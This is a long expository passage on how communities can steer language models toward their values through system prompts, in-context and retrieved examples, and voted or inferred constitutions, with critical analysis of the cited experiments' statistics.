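Even just naming a value in the prompt affects a model's replies. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had an older model with 13 billion parameters continue 1,000 everyday dialogues, with and without a request to follow a named value. They used an automatic classifier to check for the value in the reply and the turn before it. The classifier detected tradition in 51 percent of cases without the request and 81 percent with it. Detection of conformity, meaning restraint out of regard for other people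 and social rules, rose only from 41 to 51 percent. The classifier was often wrong, and detecting a value in a reply doesn't show that the reply gives good advice.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on dilemmas in which two values conflict. By default, both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked tradition sixth of ten values. The researchers then told each model to treat one value as its "single supreme principle" and defined that value, repeating this for all ten values. The chosen value came first in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two of them, but in others it had ranked ninth or last.

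Most communities have several values that sometimes conflict, and a list of them doesn't specify which should give way. Suppose the system prompt includes the line "Respect elders," and a member writes that her grandfather wants a three-day wake at home, while she and her sister would prefer a short service. The model could advise the sisters to follow their grandfather's wishes, or it could propose a compromise and suggest a respectful way to raise it. Both answers fit the line, so the model's defaults will determine which one it gives.

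Those inclinations aren't stable either. In experiments by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, all ten models gave tradition more weight in concrete dilemmas than in an abstract questionnaire. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, nine of the ten reduced that weight. The sisters might get different advice depending on how urgent their message sounded.

Bayes' rule shows why a vague line does so little. If a model is treated as a probability distribution over whole documents, then for a system prompt s, a question x and two possible answers a and b,

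P(a | s, x) / P(b | s, x) = [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] × [P(s | a, x) / P(s | b, x)]

The first factor on the right is the model's default odds. The second is how much more likely the prompt's text is to accompany answer a than answer b. Suppose a is the advice to follow the grandfather, b is the compromise, and the model prefers b by 20 to 1. "Respect elders" could easily accompany either answer. If it is twice as likely to accompany a as b, the model still prefers the compromise by 10 to 1.

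Now suppose the prompt contains the sentence "When an elder and younger relatives disagree about a ceremony, advise them to follow the elder's decision and help them carry it out." This sentence would rarely appear with advice to compromise. If it is 1,000 times as likely to appear with a as with that advice, the model's odds become 50 to 1 in favor of a. These numbers are invented, and a post-trained model fits the formula only roughly, but they illustrate the effect of adding the sentence.

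The new sentence settles only disagreements about ceremonies. If the grandfather also wants his granddaughter to stop taking her medicine, the community may want the opposite answer, in which case the prompt needs another sentence: "On medical questions, advise following the doctor, and suggest a respectful way to explain this to the elder." No community can foresee every conflict, so the prompt should also tell the model what to do when no rule applies. For example, the model could set out both views and suggest that the member ask the council.

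### Whether stronger models do better

The low scores on these benchmarks may understate what a good system prompt can do. In STEER-BENCH and CommunityBench, models had to predict a community's answer from a name, some samples or a short profile. Neither benchmark gave them detailed instructions, which stronger models follow better. A community that writes its own prompt can state the answer, so the model only has to apply it.

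The best evidence that this works for values comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues. Besides testing the "supreme principle", they asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to take one side of each dilemma, the other side or neither. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the answers shifted in the expected order. But GPT-4o scored the answers, and each prompt favored one side of a two-sided conflict. None of these experiments asked a community's members to describe it in detail and then judge the resulting answers.

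Evidence that larger models are easier to steer is mixed. In STEER-BENCH, the gain from adding a community's name grew steadily across five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 points for the smallest to 6 for the largest. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models matched human ratings better overall, but size barely correlated (0.016) with how much a demographic profile helped. A larger model may be better at reading a description that contains real information, but a bare label gives it no more information to use.

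The choice of model family may matter more than model size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested models with prompts that favored either government power or individual rights. How far the answers moved depended on the model family and the language, while different sizes within a family generally behaved alike. Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more in some languages than in others. A nation or congregation whose members write in another language should therefore test its prompt in that language, on more than one model, before relying on it.

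## Putting examples in the prompt, fixed or retrieved

A community can also steer the model by putting examples of its judgments in the prompt. Each example has a member's message, the reply the community preferred and perhaps the one it rejected. The new message comes last, in the same layout but without a reply. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so the model tends to write a reply that fits the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. Like a system prompt, the examples affect the model's replies only while they are in the prompt.

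Bayes' rule suggests why the first few examples matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a model favors a secular reply over a religious one by 20 to 1, and that each example of a preferred religious reply doubles the odds of another. The religious reply then has a probability of 62 percent after five examples and 98 percent after ten. More examples on the same point would change almost nothing, though examples on other points still could. Real examples overlap in what they convey, so their effects don't multiply so neatly.

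Examples can convey things that members find hard to put into words. But the model has to infer which features of the preferred replies matter. If every preferred reply is both devout and short, the model may copy the length as readily as the devotion.

### Three examples for an untuned model

Much of the interest in steering by example goes back to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, which tend to repeat a question or invent new ones instead of answering. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three fixed demonstrations before every question, 671 words in all. They wrote the answers in the demonstrations in the style of a polished assistant, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question and a short summary.

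OpenAI models then scored the answers to 1,000 test questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, 4.33 with three and 4.37 with eight. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with three examples, while the version its developer had fine-tuned averaged 4.44.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on more models and an established benchmark scored out of 10. In most cases, models prompted with URIAL scored lower than the versions their developers had post-trained. Pretrained GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, while post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.99. Some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text. With those settings, one Mistral model scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them.

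The drop was largest in the second reply of a conversation, where the pretrained GPT-4's score fell from 7.96 to 5.04. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because every demonstration was a single exchange. When they extended the three demonstrations to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A community that expects long conversations should therefore include some in its examples.

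The answers in the examples also have to fit their questions. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 6.95 to 5.69 with three examples and from 7.81 to 2.13 with six. The model scored 6.25 with no examples, so mismatched examples can be worse than none. Earlier research had found that random labels do little harm in classification tasks.

These experiments measured general helpfulness, which a community already gets by starting from a post-trained model. They show that a few examples can set the form and tone of an answer, but they don't test whether examples can convey a group's values.

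### Which examples, and in what order

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. For each annotator, they put one, two, four or eight of that person's earlier judgments in the prompt and had a model predict 60 others. The largest improvement over a model with no examples was 9.9 percentage points. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped most, while adding records of how they had clicked through the task often made predictions worse. The benefit from explanations is a good reason to store a written one with each verdict.

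He and colleagues predicted individuals' judgments, though, and a group's majority view may be easier or harder to predict. People whose judgments were further from the consensus were harder to predict, and communities with unusual values could be too. The researchers drew only one random set of examples for each person and condition, so some differences between conditions may be due to chance.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, measured how much the choice of examples affects accuracy on a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave five small models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, up to 15 examples and repeated each test with ten random sets. At each model's best setting, their confidence intervals imply that accuracy typically varied from one set to another by between 0.2 points (Gemma 2 9B) and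 6 points (Llama 3.2 3B). If a community tries two prompts on a small model and sees a 3-point difference, that difference may be due only to which examples it happened to pick.

A single example can also bias the model's judgments. On a task with three possible labels for whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.1 8B gave almost exactly the right mix of labels when its one example showed a sentence that did follow. When the example was a neutral pair, about 30 percent of its answers would have had to change for the mix to be right. Phi-4 Mini did badly on the same task with up to five examples, and with one it gave the same label nearly every time. With 15 examples it matched Gemma 2, which is more than twice its size. A prompt should therefore include cases that the community decided in different ways, such as some where it preferred the model's default.

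Exact balance between categories seems less important. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Drawing examples at random from the whole collection worked better than drawing the same number from each category, although this may partly reflect better results on the common categories. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3 percent. A community can easily check how much order matters by running its test cases with the examples in several orders.

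### Hundreds of examples at once

A few hundred examples now fit in one prompt. The demonstrations in URIAL averaged about 210 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 300 of them would take about 64,000, half the limit of the Llama models that Upasani and colleagues used.

How much the extra examples help depends on the task. In the bank experiment, accuracy kept rising until the prompt held between 3,850 and 5,390 examples, because the model had 77 categories to learn. On tasks with fewer distinctions, the gains came early. When Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts from documents, four examples raised its accuracy from 40 to 87 percent, and 32 raised it to 90. Open-ended writing gained least. A standard score for English-to-German translation rose from 34.5 to 37.0 with four examples and to 37.5 with 32. Upasani and colleagues think examples add little when the model already learned the task in pretraining.

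Other models also gained little from long prompts. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's predictions on tables of data by about 4.7 percent and o3-mini's by about 1.8 percent. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop past 900 examples for two Qwen2.5 models. Newer models have replaced all of these and may use long prompts better.

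None of these studies put hundreds of a community's own judgments in one prompt. If values behave like the other open-ended tasks, the first few dozen examples should provide most of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for general helpfulness, where scores leveled off after 10 to 30 examples. They also found that adding one well-chosen example to URIAL's three could help as much as adding dozens of random ones. They tried 100 candidates and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark, which inflates the result, but that example also helped Llama 3.1 8B on a second benchmark.

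### Retrieving cases from a store

If only a few examples count at a time, a community can choose different ones for each question. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed that communities collect judged cases for a model to follow, much as courts follow precedents. The main argument for this, described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that people can often agree on a particular case even when they can't agree on a general principle or what it means.

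Retrieval works in four steps:

1. The community saves each case with its verdict, the reason for it, the date and an anonymous member number.
2. An embedding model turns the text of each case into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a member asks something new, the same model turns the question into a vector, and a search program finds the stored vectors closest to it.
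4. The program copies the closest cases into the prompt, along with their verdicts and reasons, and the language model writes its answer.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The community can change the model's answers by adding or deleting a case, without training. It can also look up which cases were in the prompt when an answer went wrong. Retrieving examples makes replies somewhat slower, because the computer has to process them afresh for every question, while it can process a fixed set once and reuse the result.

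Choosing examples by similarity can greatly reduce the number needed. In the bank experiment, a prompt with 77 examples, the closest from each category, gave 83.4 percent accuracy, while 5,390 random examples gave 82.3 percent. But when Upasani and colleagues kept adding the closest examples from each category until the prompt held 5,390, accuracy fell to 67.4 percent. They suggest the examples had become repetitive. A community should retrieve a few close cases from a store varied enough to contain them.

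Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested retrieval on groups' own decisions. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether comments should stay up, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. A language model marked each retrieved case as a precedent or not applicable, and the precedents determined the decision. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's own decisions 21 to 33 percentage points more often than giving the model written guidelines did. The gains were significant only when the precedents were binding. Retrieving more cases helped in most groups.

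Those gains are large, but the guidelines were the forums' own rules and a set of instructions for rating toxicity. A system prompt written for the model, with explicit priorities, might have narrowed the gap. The model also only had to choose a verdict, which is easier to copy from a precedent than a whole answer is.

A large collection of examples can't make up for poor ones. When Lin and colleagues retrieved examples for Llama 2 7B from a collection of 800,000, the model's average score was 3.72, compared with 4.33 when they used three handwritten examples. The handwritten prompt, called URIAL, also included general instructions, but Zhao and colleagues later found that those made little difference.

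### When the closest case shows the wrong norm

In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieving examples by similarity alone can pick the wrong case. Suppose someone asks, "Should I believe in God?", and the store contains a question about the pros and cons of religion and another about lying to a friend to spare their feelings. Retrieval by similarity would return the religion question for every group. But one group may care most that an assistant stays out of personal decisions, and its verdict on the question about the friend may show that more clearly.

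SPICA therefore scores each stored case on how the group judged it. Each case has a prompt and five kinds of reply, which are a refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives and an opinion. Members rate each reply from 1 to 5. Two scores come from these ratings:

- *Stability* is minus the variance of members' ratings of the same reply, averaged over the replies. It is highest, at zero, when members agree.
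- *Contrast* is the variance of one member's ratings across the replies, averaged over the members. It is high when members care which reply the model gives.

With two members and two replies, A and B, the scores work out as follows:

| Ratings | Stability | Contrast | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members give A 5 and B 1 | 0 | 4 | A strong shared preference |
| Both members give A 3 and B 3 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |
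| One gives A 5 and B 1, the other A 1 and B 5 | −4 | 4 | A sharp disagreement |

SPICA combines the scores with d, the ordinary distance between the stored case and the new question:

adjusted distance = w₁ × d + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c

The system retrieves the cases with the lowest adjusted distance. For each group, it fits the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant c separately, using linear regression to predict how far the group's ratings on a stored case will differ from its ratings on a new question.

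Chen, Feng and colleagues tested this on four groups of Americans (religious and non-religious Democrats and Republicans), with a store of 360 cases. For GPT-4o, the new scoring reduced the mismatch between retrieved cases and the group's actual preferences from 1.602 to 1.419, about 11 percent. They measured this on the same 150 questions they had used to set the weights, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new questions.

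Another 120 people rated GPT-4o's answers to 75 new questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary retrieval by similarity raised ratings by 0.019 over the unsteered model and SPICA raised them by 0.072, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Both Republican groups rated SPICA's answers 0.16 points higher than those from ordinary retrieval, while both Democratic groups slightly preferred ordinary retrieval. The difference was just significant among non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044), but with four groups tested, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck.

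With Llama 3 8B, SPICA made almost no difference to the ratings. It also had no clear advantage when the researchers pooled the four groups into one, presumably because the pooled group shared few norms. A congregation might have stronger norms than any of these demographic groups, but the experiment can't show whether SPICA would work better there.

SPICA's scoring also needs more judgments than ordinary retrieval, because measuring stability requires at least two ratings of each reply. The study guaranteed only two ratings per group for each case, and two people often agree by chance. In an earlier test with GPT-4o, showing the model both the group's favorite and least favorite replies worked better than showing only the favorite. A small community can copy this method more easily, because preference pairs already include the rejected reply.

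### Mod-Guide

For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) worked with members of two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma, to build a retrieval system. It gives feedback on social media posts that contain no open hatred but that these communities may find insensitive.

Eleven members of each community took part for a month in late 2024, the Hindus in a private Facebook group and the Chakma in a private WhatsApp group. They shared posts that had hurt them, especially ones that the majority or the platforms' moderators had dismissed as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each, drawing on scripture, rights documents and their own experience. In one post, the writer refused to help guard Hindu temples and offered to help break the idols instead. A participant explained what idols mean in different schools of Hindu thought. The groups collected 53 instances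 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma, 132 in all, or an average of six per member.

The researchers put all the text into Bengali and split it into chunks of up to 512 characters. For each post under review, the system retrieved the two closest chunks. They chose two in case the split had separated a post from its explanation. GPT-4 then wrote feedback in Bengali in one of five roles: teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector.

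Das and colleagues first compared GPT-4's feedback with and without retrieval. The wording differed significantly (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵⁴), but that doesn't show that retrieval improved the feedback.

Two experts, one from each community, then checked the feedback on ten posts. The Hindu expert found most of it somewhat correct but considered GPT-4's answers without retrieval shallower. The other expert examined a post telling people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 judged the post neither hurtful nor insensitive without retrieval, but with retrieval it called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. The expert considered the answer with retrieval more accurate. Both versions missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post.

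Finally, 15 people from majority and minority backgrounds chose which of the five roles gave the most useful feedback. Their choices varied with ethnicity (p = 0.0104) but showed no clear link to religion (p = 0.596). They compared the roles only with each other, so the results don't show whether they found retrieval useful. Splitting 15 people across two ethnic groups and five roles leaves an average of 1.5 per combination, too few for the test to be reliable. Counting several choices from each person would enlarge the sample, but those choices wouldn't be independent.

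The evaluation shows that 22 people can build a usable store in a month, and that the store can correct at least one judgment that GPT-4 got wrong. The evaluation can't establish an adherence rate. Even if all ten answers had been right, a system that is right only 74 percent of the time would do equally well about once in 20 tries. The test posts also came from the collection, so the search could find the post under review with its explanation attached, and new posts would be harder. Since the collection contained only posts that members found insensitive, the test couldn't show how often the system would object to harmless ones.

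A community could fix both problems with little effort by keeping 30 of its cases out of the store and testing on those and on 30 ordinary posts that members consider harmless.

### Where retrieval fails

A basic search always returns the closest cases, even when none is close. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user with a stored preference for a lively home full of guests who asked for help with a moody cat. Adding the preference to the prompt made irrelevant words such as "reunion" much more likely to appear in the answer. A community can set a minimum similarity below which the search returns nothing and the model relies on the system prompt. It can also have the model discard cases that don't apply, as Chen and Zhang did.

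Stored cases can also contradict each other, because members disagree or have changed their minds. If the search returns one case with a single vote, the verdict may reflect a minority view. Retrieving three such cases that raise the same issue gives some of the benefit of three votes on one case, because their majority is more reliable. But a model may not weigh the three verdicts equally, so the prompt should state how to handle a split, for example by following the majority or reporting that members disagree.

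The hardest failure to notice is retrieving a case that shares a topic with the question but involves a different value. "My grandfather wants a three-day wake" and "My grandfather wants me to stop taking my medicine" use many of the same words, so a search could easily return the first when a member asks about the second, and the model might then advise her to obey. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested a related problem with personal preferences. Preferences about unrelated subjects helped a model predict a person's choice when they reflected the same personality trait, but adding mismatched preferences reduced accuracy.

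Written reasons may also help with retrieval. A community could have the model first write down the issue at stake in a new question, such as "an elder's wish against a doctor's advice", and search the stored reasons for that instead. This would depend on the model identifying the issue correctly, and none of these studies tried it.

### How coverage grows with the store

Das and colleagues leave the effect of the store's size to future work, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose members ask 1,000 kinds of question, and the second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The community fills its store with cases drawn at random from these questions. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all questions, the chance that a store of n cases contains at least one of the same kind as a new question is

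coverage = 1 − Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The table also gives the chance of finding at least three, enough for a majority.

| Cases in the store | At least one of the same kind | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 300 | 64% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 61% |

Each time the store roughly triples, coverage rises by about 15 points. The exact figures depend on the assumed number of kinds of question, but diminishing returns are typical when a few questions are common and most are rare. A community that could identify the 300 most common kinds of question and judge one case of each would cover 84 percent of what members ask, compared with 64 percent for 300 random cases.

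## Constitutions written by members or inferred from their judgments

The principles in a constitution apply even to questions that no member has judged, whereas retrieval helps only with questions that resemble a stored case. Members can write a constitution by proposing principles and voting on them, or a language model can infer one from the members' preference pairs.

### Drafting by vote

The best-documented drafting exercise took place in 2023. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

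1. The organizers posted 21 sample statements on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's proposals. In pilots without samples, participants were often confused and proposed rules that no constitution could enforce.
2. Each participant voted on at least 30 statements and could then add new ones. Together they cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.
3. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
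4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and ranked the statements by their support in both groups.
5. The organizers kept the top statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The ranking used a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement s and k opinion groups, it is

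GAC(s) = P₁(agree with s) × P₂(agree with s) × … × Pₖ(agree with s)

where Pᵢ is the estimated probability that a random member of group i agrees. Suppose a community of 200 splits into groups of 150 and 50. If 90 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 75 percent support overall but scores only 0.27. A statement with 75 percent support in both groups scores 0.56.

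Huang and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.723, equivalent to about 85 percent support in each of two groups, so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The same cutoff would be much stricter in a community with more groups, since 85 percent support in each of four groups scores only 0.52.

The score also protects only groups that the software detects. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. A minority of 20 in a community of 200 could easily end up inside a larger group, where its dissent would barely lower the score.

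Huang and colleagues then trained one version of a model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical version on Anthropic's. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two versions did equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

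A community of 200 could run the same procedure. If every member casts 30 votes on a pool of 60 statements, each statement gets about 100 votes. Members vote on principles, so all of the community's judged cases remain available for testing the result.

### Drafting in small communities

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later turned the procedure into a web tool for any group. The tool doesn't change the model's weights. For each question, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. CIP's *Community Models* describes how Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and a group of formerly incarcerated people used the tool. All three groups finished a constitution, but their members made little use of the chatbots afterward. CIP says this is because a person alone with a chatbot can ask for what they want.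 It now considers such constitutions more useful in shared systems that no single user can adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor.

CIP also noticed that people tend to state abstract values before concrete needs. An interfaith group in CIP's *Community Model Library* asked for a model that takes many belief systems into account without ranking them, which gives little guidance on any particular question. Under the formerly incarcerated group's much more specific constitution, the model should always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, because the usual advice can put people on parole at risk. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research that similarly found specific principles gave finer control, though a few general ones were enough to make a model relatively harmless.

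Concrete test cases can help members improve the instructions they write. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the members of a Discord server write instructions for a shared bot. The tool uses language models to look for phrases in a draft that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects, and to write test cases that show the problem. Ninety people compared these targeted cases with ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most found that the targeted cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions and rated those cases as more likely to divide opinion.

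Thirty-one people from six servers, which had between 5 and 429 members, then used the tool for five days. They saved 800 test cases and put 69 sets of instructions into use. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture at 6.1 on average. But these people had written the instructions themselves, and in the largest server they were 6 of 429 members. Many of the instructions were also lighthearted, such as one that had the bot calm angry members like a cowboy soothing a horse. The study shows that a few members can write detailed instructions within a week, but not whether the rest of the community would accept them.

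### Inferring principles from preference pairs

A community that has already judged cases can have a model draft the principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They look for the constitution c that maximizes

agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p₀ is the set of original verdicts and p_M(c) is the set of verdicts that a model M gives when it judges the same pairs by c. Their method has five steps:

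1. A model reads each preference pair and proposes several principles that could explain the verdict, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program uses an embedding model to cluster principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each cluster.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and says which reply the principle favors or that it doesn't apply.
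5. The program discards principles that do more harm than good or apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement fell on every dataset they tried.

To test whether the method could capture unusual preferences, the researchers reversed every verdict in a set of ordinary human judgments. By default, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed verdicts. With a constitution inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of the reversed verdicts on 65 other pairs. When the researchers repeated the test with 324 pairs for inferring the constitution and 324 others for testing it, agreement rose from 34 to 61 percent, so five times as much data brought no visible benefit. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the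 same constitutions.

It is hard to get a model to follow reversed verdicts, but they are easy to summarize because one rule (prefer the worse answer) covers nearly all of them. A real community agrees with the model's defaults on many questions and disagrees on others, so describing its values probably takes more rules.

Findeis and colleagues also inferred constitutions for two groups of people born in different regions, one from 30 pairs and the other from 80. Each constitution reproduced its own group's verdicts better than the other group's. One group seemed to want concise answers, while the other often wanted more detail. However, there were too few pairs to set any aside for testing. Every pair in a group's set also involved the same model, so the rules may partly describe that model's style.

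### Why written reasons help

A judgment fits many principles, and the model may infer the wrong one. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English. The other says it doesn't understand the two odd words and asks for context. An annotator preferred the second reply, which is longer and more detailed, so a model might infer that people want detail. But the annotator's written reason was that the request for English seemed dismissive.

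Bell and colleagues therefore infer principles from annotators' reasons as well as their choices. They add principles from a separate survey that asked people what values an AI should follow, because values that the model already respects seldom come up in the judged cases. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the reasons but in 11.5 percent of the survey answers. A community that infers its constitution only from the base model's errors could likewise have no rule for something it cares about deeply. If it later switched to another base model, its constitution would not protect that value.

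Forty-one of 51 people preferred the resulting constitution to one from the original method. This preference doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, since half the principles came from the survey. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, those from the two constitutions scored about the same. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. They regard an inferred constitution as a candidate for members to discuss and ratify, since nobody has yet voted for any of it.

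### Spec learning

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) adapts the method to produce a system prompt, called a specification. A model proposes principles from about 20 preference pairs, and a program clusters the principles and removes duplicates. The system then validates the principles on held-out pairs, with the two replies in both orders, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they are right. Another model writes up the best ones as a prompt of 150 to 300 words. A community that follows this procedure has to set aside some pairs for validation.

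Krishnan and colleagues compared this prompt with DPO on seven public datasets, using Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model since superseded. For each dataset, they made one version of the model with a prompt from 20 random pairs and another with a LoRA adapter trained by DPO on about 1,000 pairs. A judge model, GLM-5.1, compared the two versions' answers, in most cases to 100 new requests. The table shows how often each version won.

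| Dataset | Written rules against base model | DPO against base model | Written rules against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Code with planted bugs | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Secure code | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Therapy replies | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General requests | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 75% |

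The 75 percent average is somewhat inflated because Krishnan and colleagues chose the best of three proposer models for each dataset after seeing the results. With the same proposer for every dataset, the written rules beat DPO in 69 to 71 percent of comparisons on average.

Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The two methods improved on the base model about equally, so they should have roughly tied when compared head to head. The judge's verdicts were also circular on 13 to 25 percent of requests, depending on the dataset, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random verdicts would be circular 25 percent of the time. The comparison with the base model suggests a more modest conclusion, that 20 pairs turned into a prompt helped about as much as 1,000 pairs used for DPO. That would still be one-fiftieth of the data, although Krishnan and colleagues tried only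 one DPO recipe, and a better-tuned one might have helped more.

### How reliable the judge was

Before the main experiment, Krishnan and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 on pairs with known verdicts. It matched the verdict on 14 of 20 pairs in mathematics (70 percent), 12 of 20 on misconceptions (60 percent), 26 of 40 on technical questions (65 percent) and 30 of 40 on general requests (75 percent). Random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time, yet they describe the first three results as clearly above chance.

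This makes the largest wins difficult to interpret. The judge was right 65 percent of the time on technical questions. If it were equally unreliable when comparing the two versions' answers, the written rules could win only about 65 percent of comparisons even if their answer was better every time, but they won 83 percent. Perhaps those answers were easier to tell apart than the test pairs. The judge may also have rewarded something that the people behind the dataset didn't care about. Length doesn't explain the result, since adjusting for it left the 83 percent unchanged.

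A different judge could also change the result. With the same settings, the written rules beat DPO on general requests 58 percent of the time when GLM-5.1 was the judge and 29 percent when a Gemma model was. On the therapy replies, GLM-5.1 gave no usable verdict about 70 percent of the time, which left fewer than 40 comparisons. No people judged the answers.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested the inferred principles without using win rates. For each held-out pair of replies, they had a judge count how many principles each reply satisfied, and predicted that people would prefer the one with the higher count. On secure code, these predictions were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the judge had no principles. On four other datasets, the principles changed accuracy by 5 percentage points or less, and lowered it on two of them. As in the experiment by Findeis and colleagues,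 written principles helped most where the model judged poorly without them.

### How many pairs, and which ones

More pairs brought no reliable gain. With the Gemma model as judge, the written rules beat DPO in an average of 64 percent of comparisons with 10 pairs, 65 percent with 20 and 62 percent with 50. Results on individual datasets varied much more. On misconceptions, the rules won 93 percent of comparisons with 20 pairs, 27 percent with 30 and 75 percent with 40. A community that compiles a single prompt could get a bad one by chance, so it should compile several and compare them on cases it has set aside.

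When the prompt was a paragraph describing a character, random pairs had a win rate of 70 percent on five datasets, compared with 46 to 58 percent for pairs that a program had selected based on the quality of their replies. When similar principles were written as a numbered list, random pairs had a win rate of only 47 percent, and pairs whose replies were close in quality did best, at 58 percent. The program also didn't consider values when selecting pairs, so the result doesn't mean that a community should stop looking for cases where the base model gets the community's values wrong.

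An average win rate can also hide the benefit of extra pairs, because rare questions have little effect on it. Suppose a principle matters in one case out of 50. A random set of 20 pairs has a 67 percent chance of containing no such case, while a set of 300 has less than a 1 percent chance. A principle that matters in one case out of ten will come up in about two of 20 pairs, and a useless rule would get both right a quarter of the time, so with dozens of candidate rules, some will pass by luck. Twenty random pairs would probably miss a principle like the rule about parole officers, which members can simply write down. Even if a model proposed that rule, the 10 percent cutoff used by Findeis and colleagues might remove it.

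### When preferences fit into a few rules

Written rules did worst on general requests, where they won 55 percent of comparisons with the base model, a result consistent with chance. DPO won 70 percent of its comparisons. Varying the number of pairs from 10 to 50 made no consistent difference.

Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to how well the preferences compress. In the dataset of code with planted bugs, nearly every verdict follows from a few rules about correct, runnable code, and 20 pairs are plenty to reveal them. The general requests could be about anything, and the standards for a good recipe have little to do with those for a good apology, so a 300-word prompt can't hold a separate standard for each kind of request. DPO doesn't require the standards to be written out, so its adapter can learn many small regularities from 1,000 pairs.

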